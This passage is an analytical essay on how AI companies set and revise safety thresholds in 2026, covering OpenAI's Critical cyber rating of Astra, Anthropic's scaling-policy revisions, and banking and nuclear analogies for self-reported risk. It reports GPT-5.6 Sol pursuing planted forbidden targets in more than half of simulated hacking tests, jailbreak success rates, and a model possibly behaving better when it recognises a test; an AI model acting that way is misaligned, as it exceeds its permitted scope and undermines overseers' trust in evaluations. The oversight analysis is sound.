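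On 20 July, OpenAI described a different failure in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A model built for very long tasks had already been through the company's existing tests, but when staff used it, it failed in ways those tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

### From warning to release

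On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security controls and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on its model because of cyber risk.

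The warning was arguably late. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported in July that AI safety experts already saw the break-in as a sign of Critical ability. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High, and the framework does not automatically cover a research model that nobody plans to release. OpenAI tests a model during development if its own forecasts suggest it could pose a severe risk, so it may decide not to test a model it underestimates.

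On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had already paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI also promised to revise the framework. In 2025 it had expected to do this before any model reached Critical, but it was still using the 2025 definition when it classified Astra.

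OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but kept some smaller experiments on hold. The run was for future versions of Astra, so OpenAI had resumed work on more capable models before it released the current version.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days in its attacks. In separate tests with experts, it found a way to take over a computer when someone opened a file in a well-defended browser.

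In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, and it released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to give other defenders this access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

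### What the release numbers measured

OpenAI supported its decision with several comparisons between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful cyber requests disguised by jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% | OpenAI's own set of requests |
| Trying to reach forbidden targets | 56% of tests | None | Simulated hacking tasks, without the usual safeguards |
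| Flags for more serious misbehaviour | – | About half as many as Sol | Simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. The share of these prompts that the model failed to refuse fell from 41% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra, a factor of 4.8. If attackers made 4.8 times as many attempts on Astra as on Sol, the same number would get through. But Astra is much better at hacking, so each success could do more damage. If the average success did twice as much harm, 2.4 times as many attempts would be enough to cause the same total harm as on Sol.

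Attackers can also keep trying. If each try has an 8.5% chance of success, ten independent tries would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Some of those successes would still face OpenAI's other defences, such as misuse classifiers and closer monitoring of risky accounts. OpenAI did not publish a success rate for attacks on all these defences together, or the number of requests in the test. The 91.5% is therefore good evidence that the new model refuses more than the old one, but it does not reliably indicate how often attackers will succeed.

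OpenAI created the test with forbidden targets in response to the Hugging Face break-in. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks, asked each model to develop exploits and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Sol went after them in more than half the tests, but Astra never did. Astra also solved some of the tasks legitimately, so it wasn't simply refusing to take part.

Astra's score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% if OpenAI ran 100 tests, or about 0.3% if it ran 1,000. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of tests. Even at 0.3%, a company running 10,000 similar tasks should expect about 30 attempts. The test also closely resembles a failure that OpenAI had just spent weeks trying to fix. Astra's score suggests that the fix works in that situation, but it is much weaker evidence about other kinds of failure. A model that recognised the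 setup as a test might also behave better in it than in real use.

The simulation of ordinary coding tasks probably reflects everyday behaviour better, but it shows a much smaller improvement, which doubling the number of tasks would cancel out. OpenAI also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, which weakens one of the defences behind these scores.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the model, includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, alongside OpenAI's own. But OpenAI decided what results would be good enough.

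### Did the threshold restrain OpenAI?

There is a good case that OpenAI took the threshold seriously. If it had treated the threshold as a formality, it would have had little reason to announce that Astra had crossed it. JPMorgan adopted a model that halved its measured risk during a breach, whereas OpenAI gave Astra a worse rating, delayed parts of its development, paid for more monitoring and limited access to its most dangerous abilities. OpenAI also warned customers that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called OpenAI's approach a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models.

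The threshold doesn't account for all of OpenAI's precautions. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time that OpenAI had held back development over safety, and noted that the framework had committed the company to pausing at Critical. But in its September account, OpenAI said that the two-week pause came after the Hugging Face break-in and was meant to secure the training systems. In August, the company had told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. Still, after a public break-in, it might have done much of this without any framework. The threshold most clearly affected monitoring, which OpenAI extended from training and evaluation to all of Astra's work with tools once it thought that Astra might be Critical.

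Others could reasonably see the same events as a warning level turning into a condition for release. For a Critical model, the 2025 framework called for a halt until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI worked out those safeguards over a few weeks while the finished model awaited release, and continued smaller-scale training in the meantime. It announced the Critical rating and its approval of the safeguards on the same day, so the confirmed rating delayed the release by only two days. Most of the delay came earlier, while the rating was still provisional.

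The framework always allowed OpenAI to release a Critical model with sufficient safeguards, so this criticism goes too far if it implies that OpenAI turned a ban into a permission. The weakness is that OpenAI didn't define "sufficient" until it needed to, and a company in that position can easily settle on a standard that its product already meets. Under the framework, staff set a pass mark for each safeguard, but OpenAI's September announcement gave Astra's refusal score of 91.5% without one. If OpenAI set a pass mark of, say, 90% before the test, the release depended on the result. If it decided what was enough after seeing the score, the score may only have justified a release that it was going to approve anyway.

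Exposure has grown since the release. OpenAI (2026) added a section to Astra's system card on 29 September about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, according to the card's change log. Such an agent has more chances to do something harmful than one that answers a question and waits. On 5 November OpenAI also announced GPT-6 Cyber, a product for cybersecurity agents, listed on its *Safety* news page. Neither product proves risk compensation, because companies normally build on a new model whatever its safety scores.

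The evidence doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if Astra had scored worse. If Astra had refused only 59% of the jailbreak requests, as Sol did, OpenAI might have kept it inside the company for months, released it with tighter limits, or released it on the same day with more monitoring. As with Anthropic's browser tool, only the difference between that decision and the actual one would be risk compensation.

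Judging the threshold itself would require a separate comparison with what OpenAI would have done with the same model and test results but no framework. It might have released Astra earlier with weaker safeguards, in which case the threshold reduced the risk. Or it might have hesitated longer without an agreed procedure that could end in approval. There is no direct evidence either way, but the drawbacks that OpenAI accepted make the first possibility more likely.

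### Can completed safety checks give false assurance?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI company could complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster. The idea comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its seven astronauts. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. By the night before the last launch, engineers who wanted a delay had to prove flying was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

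Like a good safety score, a record of safe flights can lead people to accept a risk they would once have refused. This can happen without anyone deciding to take more risk, because people's idea of what is normal changes gradually, even when they are competent and follow the rules throughout.

Barkett and colleagues identify four causes: pressure to produce, reassurance from past success, information that fails to reach the people in charge, and oversight that loses its independence. They find all four in AI companies. For example, when a model passes its tests and causes no catastrophe, the company takes this as proof that both the model and the tests are sound, and the next, more capable model faces less resistance.

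Barkett and colleagues' evidence shows that this can happen, but not how often. Besides Challenger, they discuss the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which they chose because investigators had documented them thoroughly. Organisations that face the same pressures without a disaster are rarely investigated in such detail. They acknowledge that the pattern they see in AI is also consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions.

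They cite the Hugging Face break-in in their discussion of false assurance, but it better fits another of their causes, the failure to pass on information. One OpenAI team saw warning signs in May, but the people who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of those signs. OpenAI never ran the monitors on these evaluations, so the monitors could not have wrongly cleared them. False assurance may explain why the company felt safe without the monitors, but its published account gives too little detail to tell.

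To separate learning from drift, Barkett and colleagues propose studying how companies revise their safety policies over time. Revisions should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, but follow competitors' moves and become more permissive if standards are drifting. OpenAI's changes in August 2026 look more like learning, since they followed a break-in and an alarming test result and mostly made its rules stricter. But one episode can't establish a trend, and a company may tighten its rules after a scare and relax them later if nothing else goes wrong.

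The argument for independence is stronger. Barkett and colleagues want the power to stop a release to sit outside the management chain, which is under pressure to ship. At OpenAI, the chief executive makes the final decision unless the board reverses it. There is also a dispute about who does the safety work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

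Barkett and colleagues also recommend that a company move to each new stage of a release only when it has positive evidence of safety. OpenAI's formal rules already put the burden of proof on showing that High and Critical models are safe, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extends the idea to training by calling for structured safety arguments before a run continues. This approach protects against the reversal of the burden of proof that happened at NASA, provided the evidence is good and someone has the authority to reject it.

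## How AI companies revise their thresholds and compare themselves with competitors

Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023, and keeps a public log of what it changed and why. Five of them appeared between February and July 2026. Some revisions made the policy stricter, but several of the most important gave the company more freedom, often when an existing limit was close to taking effect.

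### From fixed commitments to version 3.0

The original policy matched each level of dangerous ability with a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them. A company that couldn't meet the required level would have to stop. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep risk "below acceptable levels".

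By then, Anthropic had adjusted several details. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and operate on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. The same revision added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research, which made the policy stricter. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that someone seeking a biological weapon was more likely to get around a model's refusals than to steal the model.

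Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), dated 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes three changes. Anthropic dropped the language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risk acceptable. It stopped setting out safeguards two capability levels ahead. It also stopped presenting the protection of its models against theft by the most capable states as its own duty, and listed it only as a recommendation for the whole industry.

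In return, Anthropic promised two kinds of publication. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall risk from the company's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why the company is going ahead. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals for security and safeguards, and the company publicly grades itself against them. Anthropic completed one of these goals, an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, almost three months before its target date, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

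Anthropic's rewrite weakened a promise that might have prevented or delayed the release of a future model. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and it promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did, so the rewrite made none of its existing products more dangerous.

It is unclear how firmly that promise bound Anthropic, because from the start the policy contained a footnote that let the company loosen its restrictions in response to competitors. In 2023 the footnote applied only to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily have thought the company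 was "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they would rather the company say honestly what it will do than make a commitment it would break. But they also think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so would no longer cause the same public outcry.

Anthropic had made four smaller revisions by July. These revisions gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, the power to demand an external review of a Risk Report. They also changed the thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current in mid-November.

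### When a test shows neither low risk nor high risk

Anthropic had expected that when a model reached one of its thresholds, everyone would be able to see that the danger had grown. Instead it found what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, its models pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that a model would help someone make a weapon in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

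When a test is inconclusive, the decision depends on the burden of proof. From October 2024, Anthropic required a positive argument that a model was well short of a threshold, and it applied the stricter safeguards in unclear cases. This is the opposite of risk compensation, because the company became more careful when a test result was inconclusive.

Anthropic says it could implement ASL-3 at a reasonable cost, but that the safeguards it had envisaged for higher levels might be impossible for one company. It cites a finding by the research institute RAND that protection against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic rewrote the policy rather than define the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, which it decided would defeat their purpose. It therefore accepted a precaution under uncertainty when doing so was fairly easy, and withdrew the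 commitment before reaching the level at which it would have become very demanding. Two decisions are limited evidence, but they suggest that a promise to be careful in doubtful cases is least reliable when the precautions are most demanding.

### Why a company might not declare a threshold crossed

A threshold that triggers a burdensome duty gives a company a reason not to admit crossing it. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic itself used this argument for version 3.0. If declaring a threshold crossed could force a pause and the evidence is ambiguous, the company can reach the convenient conclusion without anyone lying, because staff can ask for another test or give more weight to the evidence on one side.

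Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the best example for studying this incentive because the company has changed it repeatedly. In March 2025 Anthropic split it in two. A model would cross the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Crossing the lower threshold required Anthropic to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals.

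On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the lower threshold, but that this was getting harder to rule out and the judgment more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only the higher one. The timing looks bad, but Anthropic had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, whether or not they crossed the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on the day it announced its finding.

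The remaining threshold concerns the speed of progress, which Anthropic considers to have doubled if it achieves in one year what would normally take two. Suppose a company normally triples the computing power it uses for training each year and also becomes three times as efficient with it, for a combined gain of 9 times. Two such years would give a gain of 81 times, so the company would need to achieve that in one year for its progress to have doubled. Doubling the productivity of its researchers would not be enough, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

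Version 3.4 added the condition that the trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. If AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall pace was steady or slowing, the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic added the condition because it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace is weak evidence of that. But the change also made the threshold harder to cross at a time when the company was close to it.

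In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the new definition took effect. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers who worked on the question leaned towards thinking they had not, and METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version. In the example above, that would be a gain of about 76 times instead of 81.

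On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold after all. It based the declaration on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Because the declaration came so soon after Anthropic revised the definition, it seems less likely that the company made the revision to avoid ever declaring that it had met the threshold.

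The declaration also fits the theory about incentives, because by then it required much less of Anthropic. Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and an externally reviewed report. Anthropic has to halt only if it has a clear lead, or if its competitors have strong safety measures that it can't match. A company preparing to sell shares also has legal reasons to tell investors about a development like this. So the new policy may have produced a more honest warning by attaching fewer consequences to it. Whether that trade-off is good depends on how other people respond to the warning.

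Much of the evidence that outsiders need to judge AI companies' safety decisions is secret. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Outside review has still had some effect. In its earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the company's first Risk Report, from February, did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. An ordinary reader of the Risk Report could not have checked this against the private evidence METR saw.

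### Marginal risk and a rising baseline

Companies often judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people could already do without it. If a library book explains a dangerous procedure just as well, a chatbot that repeats it adds little risk. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls this approach generally sensible but objects to a newer version, in which a company compares its model with competitors' models and may weaken its safeguards if theirs are weaker.

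OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all make some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do. OpenAI can adjust its safeguards in response to a rival's release, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, and judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind is vaguer in its February 2025 framework. It recommends its safeguards to the industry and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them.

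The third version of Anthropic's policy uses comparisons with competitors throughout. It starts from weaker safeguards that the company must strengthen in certain circumstances, whereas the old policy started from strict safeguards that the company could relax if rivals fell short. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone will soon have a model past the AI research threshold, it must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level have such an argument, Anthropic must match them. If a rival finds a better safeguard that is no more expensive, Anthropic must make a serious effort to match it, but doesn't have to delay anything. If some competitors are careful and others aren't, Anthropic has no duty to delay.

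If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The company must also report its model's absolute risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the August 2026 report for covering both absolute and marginal risk, but thought it odd that the main risks did not include cyberattacks. OpenAI had just slowed work on Astra because of that danger, so a model can trigger one company's highest warning level in an area where another company has no formal threshold.

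GovAI's main worry is that comparisons with competitors could gradually lower standards. Suppose the riskiest model on the market causes 10 harms per million uses, and five companies each consider a new model acceptable if it is no more than 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available. If they take turns releasing models that use the full 10%, the first company's model causes 11 harms per million uses, the second's 12.1, and the fifth's 16.1. After each company has released three models, the newest causes 41.8, more than four times the original rate, even though each release raised the rate by only 10%. A fixed limit of 12 harms per million uses would have ruled out the second release.

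The same drift could happen among companies that allow no increase. A company can't easily test a competitor's safeguards, especially those that outsiders can't see. If each company overestimates its rivals' harm rate by 10% and relaxes its own safeguards to match that estimate, harm rates rise just as they did before, even though each company believes it is only matching the others.

Matching a competitor can also increase total harm directly. Suppose two companies' models are each used 1 million times a year. The careless company's model causes 10 harms per million uses and the careful company's causes 2, for a total of 12. If the careful company relaxes its safeguards to match, the total rises to 20, even though neither model is riskier than the careless company's already was. GovAI makes this point about accidents, such as bad medical advice, which increase with the number of users. The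 argument is weaker for terrorism, because a terrorist needs only one poorly protected model and could already use the careless company's.

### Does a fixed limit hand the lead to less careful companies?

Anthropic defends its new approach by arguing that if a careful company stops on its own, the least careful ones will set the pace. The careful company could also no longer do safety research on the most capable models or influence the rest of the industry, Anthropic argues. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains this influence through recruitment. He writes that when new recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in that practice.

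The risk posed by competitors is a reason for a careful company to stay in the market, but a much weaker reason for it to lower its standards. In the example with two companies, if the careful company withdraws and all its users move to the careless one, the total is 20 harms a year, the same as if it had lowered its standards. If it stays and keeps its safeguards, the total is 16 even if the safeguards are so inconvenient that half its users leave for the competitor.

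The calculation leaves out the possibility that a careful company at the frontier pushes others to develop AI faster, which would make staying there more harmful than the example suggests. Amodei accepts that leading gives Anthropic more influence and also accelerates the field. He argues that laws should govern everyone's pace. Williams and Freund likewise argue that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

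Anthropic's wording also limits how far the argument supports the February rewrite. The policy describes one developer pausing while others go ahead without strong protections, but says this situation "has not yet arisen", so the company was preparing for bad behaviour it expected from competitors. Such planning is reasonable, but if several companies do it, each may weaken its promises because it expects the others to weaken theirs. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund fear that some will copy its looser commitments without its new reports.

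### Whether numbers bind more than words

Most frameworks leave companies much discretion. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues evaluated twelve frameworks against criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Hardly any company put a number on the risk it would tolerate or specified the level of capability at which it would pause development.

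This is compatible with METR's finding that eight of the twelve had conditions for halting development. A company can promise to stop until its safeguards are adequate, as OpenAI did for Critical models, without saying in advance what "adequate" means. Such a promise counts as a condition for halting even though the company decides whether it applies.

A few companies have set numerical limits. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, promised to begin a full programme of dangerous-capability tests once its models scored more than 50% on a public programming benchmark. xAI's framework of August 2025 allowed a model to be released only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. The model also had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, such as those about chemical and biological weapons.

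These limits are easy to check, but they aren't necessarily strict. A model that lies in 49% of the tests would pass. So would one that answers 4.9% of restricted requests, even though attackers can keep trying. A precise number can make a lenient limit look rigorous, and it gives developers a clear target to game.

In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its early safety policy. It disclosed the breach after a review found it, and the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the shorter deadline had led to rushed, lower-quality tests, which is quite plausible. The new version also dropped a required safety margin between tests and a rule about how much computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities, because the company thought the science wasn't ready for such precision.

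Because the rule included a number, everyone could see that Anthropic had broken it and then relaxed it. If the policy had required only "regular" testing, there would have been no breach to report. Similarly, METR could argue about whether 1.97 was close enough to 2 because Anthropic's threshold for AI research defined "dramatic acceleration" as a doubling. A numerical limit therefore probably constrains a company more by exposing it to outside scrutiny than by removing its discretion, and only if outsiders can see the measurements.

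### How to tell learning from loosening

Companies should revise their frameworks, because they wrote the early versions before they knew what the models would be like. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether revisions follow safety information or competitors' moves. Other useful checks are whether a change makes the rule stricter or looser, what reason the company gives, and whether the old limit was about to restrict something the company wanted to do.

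| Anthropic's revision | Effect on the rule | Stated reason | Was the old limit about to bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer interval between tests, October 2024 | Looser | Rushed tests were worse | Yes, it had just missed a deadline |
| New threshold for AI research, October 2024 | Stricter | Progress could outpace testing | No |
| Insiders excluded from ASL-3 security, May 2025 | Looser | Theft adds little to biological risk | Yes, ASL-3 took effect that month |
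| Lower AI research threshold and implied pause removed, February 2026 | Looser | Competitors, politics and feasibility | Probably, for the AI research threshold |
| Added condition for the AI research threshold, July 2026 | Looser | The old wording missed the real concern | Probably |

All four changes that loosened the rules came when a limit was binding or close to it. We would expect this timing if a company were weakening its rules to avoid being constrained, but also if it were clarifying them, because people learn most about a rule when they first have to apply it. Anthropic had little reason to work out exactly what "dramatic acceleration" meant while it was years away. The timing is therefore a reason to examine a revision closely, but not enough to condemn it.

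The stated reasons are a better way to tell the cases apart. Anthropic explained the changes of October 2024 and July 2026 mostly in terms of what its tests could measure, and an outsider can assess whether those explanations make sense. It justified the February 2026 rewrite largely by competition and the political climate, neither of which makes a model safer, so that rewrite is closer to drift by Barkett and colleagues' standard. Anthropic's openness about its reasons counts in its favour, because a company that wanted to hide a lower standard could have kept the old wording and interpreted it loosely.

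Anthropic didn't cite good safety scores in February or argue that its models had become safe enough to justify weaker promises. If anything, its test results had become less reassuring. The rewrite therefore resembles Lehman raising its risk limits more than a driver speeding up because the brakes are better. It could still increase exposure to risk, but risk compensation is a poor explanation for it.

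A loosened written rule may also be a poor guide to how the company will behave. On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause, Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei described his company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, and said he hoped to formalise them over time. Until then, Anthropic can end the pause whenever it chooses.

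## What regulators allow when they rely on numbers

A regulator can impose a rule that a company can't rewrite, but it often depends on the company to measure the risk. The best evidence on what happens when it does comes from banking, where supervisors have records of both the risks banks reported and the losses that followed.

### German banks' internal credit models

The 1996 Basel rules let banks use their own models for trading risk. In 2007 a new version, Basel II, extended the idea to ordinary loans. The older method required the same capital for every unsecured corporate loan, with few exceptions, however safe the borrower. Under Basel II, a bank with approved models estimated each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and a formula set the capital requirement from that estimate, with less capital required when the estimate was lower.

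*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies the change in Germany that let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data applied to do so, but they accounted for about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under the old method and some under the new one. The bank estimated default risk for all of these loans, but a low estimate reduced the capital it had to hold only under the new method.

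From 2008 to 2012, the banks' estimated default rate for loans under the new method averaged 1.8%, but the actual rate was between 2.1% and 3.0% each year. For loans under the old method, the estimated rate averaged 2.6% and the actual rate ranged from 1.9% to 2.6%. The banks were too optimistic only about loans under the new method, where their estimates affected their capital. The recession can't easily explain this difference, because the same banks held both kinds of loan throughout it.

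Behn and his co-authors also looked at firms that borrowed from two of these banks at once, with one loan under each method. A firm's chance of default doesn't depend on which method its lender uses, but the estimate of that chance for the same firm in the same year was 22% to 29% lower when it determined the bank's capital.

The formula rewards low estimates most when the borrower already looks safe, and the errors were largest there.

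| Bank's estimate of the chance of default | Capital per €100 of unsecured loans, using the bank's estimates | Same, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | €13.50 | €14.30 |

In the group of loans that banks rated safest, the average estimated default risk was 0.06%, but the actual rate was 0.53%. Each euro of capital could therefore support about €53 of these loans, instead of the €16 that the actual rate would have allowed. Random errors in honest estimates might explain part of this gap, since sorting loans by estimated risk puts accidental underestimates in the safest group. But random errors would also make the estimates in the riskiest group too high, and those were slightly too low. Using actual default rates for all four groups would have raised the required capital by €34.7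 billion, or 76%.

The banks seem to have known that loans under the new method were riskier than their models estimated. They charged higher interest on them, even to the same firm in the same year. Banks with less capital to spare also estimated a lower risk of default for the same firm. Most of the understatement came from new loans rather than from lower estimates on existing ones. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by about a percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before. Staff may have stopped recording unfavourable impressions of a borrower that the model didn't strictly require. Behn and colleagues think the banks used the discretion that the rules gave them, and don't accuse them of fraud.

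Banks that adopted the new method increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that didn't. Regulators had wanted more lending to safe borrowers, and lending did increase most to borrowers with low risk estimates, but those were the borrowers whose risk the banks understated most. This is strong evidence that a rule tied to a company's own risk score can increase exposure while the score gets worse. The researchers didn't measure how much harm or good the extra lending did, so their results don't give an offset.

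### Trading risk when capital is short

Studies of Value at Risk (VaR) had found that banks' figures were, on average, cautious in normal times. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, show that an average can hide the worst periods. They collected 497 quarterly observations of large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. A bank that calculates its VaR correctly at 99% confidence should lose more than its VaR on about 0.63 days a quarter, however much risk it takes. The average over the whole period was 0.54 days, but it was 0.09 before the crisis, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards.

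When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more of these breaches in the next quarter, after accounting for shocks that hit every bank and lasting differences between banks. Understating VaR saves capital immediately, whereas any penalty comes later, when the bank may find it easier to raise money.

A less suspicious explanation is that some banks were badly prepared for the crisis, so they lost capital and their models failed at the same time. To test this, Begley and his co-authors used supervisors' penalties for breaches. A bank with up to four breaches in a year faces no penalty. The fifth brings extra scrutiny and a higher capital requirement, so a bank that has already had five has less to lose from a sixth. Banks just over this threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just under it. Banks with five breaches may have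 somewhat worse models than banks with four, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

The link between low capital and breaches was also stronger when the whole financial system was under stress. Supervisors who relied on VaR therefore had the least reliable figures when a bank failure would have done the most damage.

### How nuclear regulators trade safety for flexibility

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) openly lets power plants give up a little measured safety in return for flexibility. Under the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), a plant that wants to test a pump less often, for example, estimates how much that would increase the frequency of serious damage to its reactor core.

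| Estimated increase in core damage, per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it, usually without asking for the plant's total risk |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The limits for accidents that quickly release a lot of radioactive material are ten times stricter. If a hundred reactors each raised their yearly chance of core damage by the full 1 in 100,000, together they would have, on average, one extra core-damage accident every thousand years.

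The change needs more than a low enough number to be approved. The plant must also follow existing regulations or obtain an exemption, monitor the effects of the change, and keep sufficient safety margins, which are the gaps between what equipment has to withstand and what would make it fail. It must also preserve defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection so that if one fails, another still works. These layers are a sturdy design, systems that prevent core damage, a structure that contains radioactive material, and plans to shelter or evacuate people nearby.

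Defence in depth matters because a risk estimate includes only the failures that somebody thought of. The NRC values the extra layers partly as protection against "unknown and unforeseen failure mechanisms". An operator therefore can't justify removing a layer just by calculating that the plant would rarely need it. The operator also can't accept more risk from fairly likely accidents in exchange for less risk from unlikely ones such as earthquakes.

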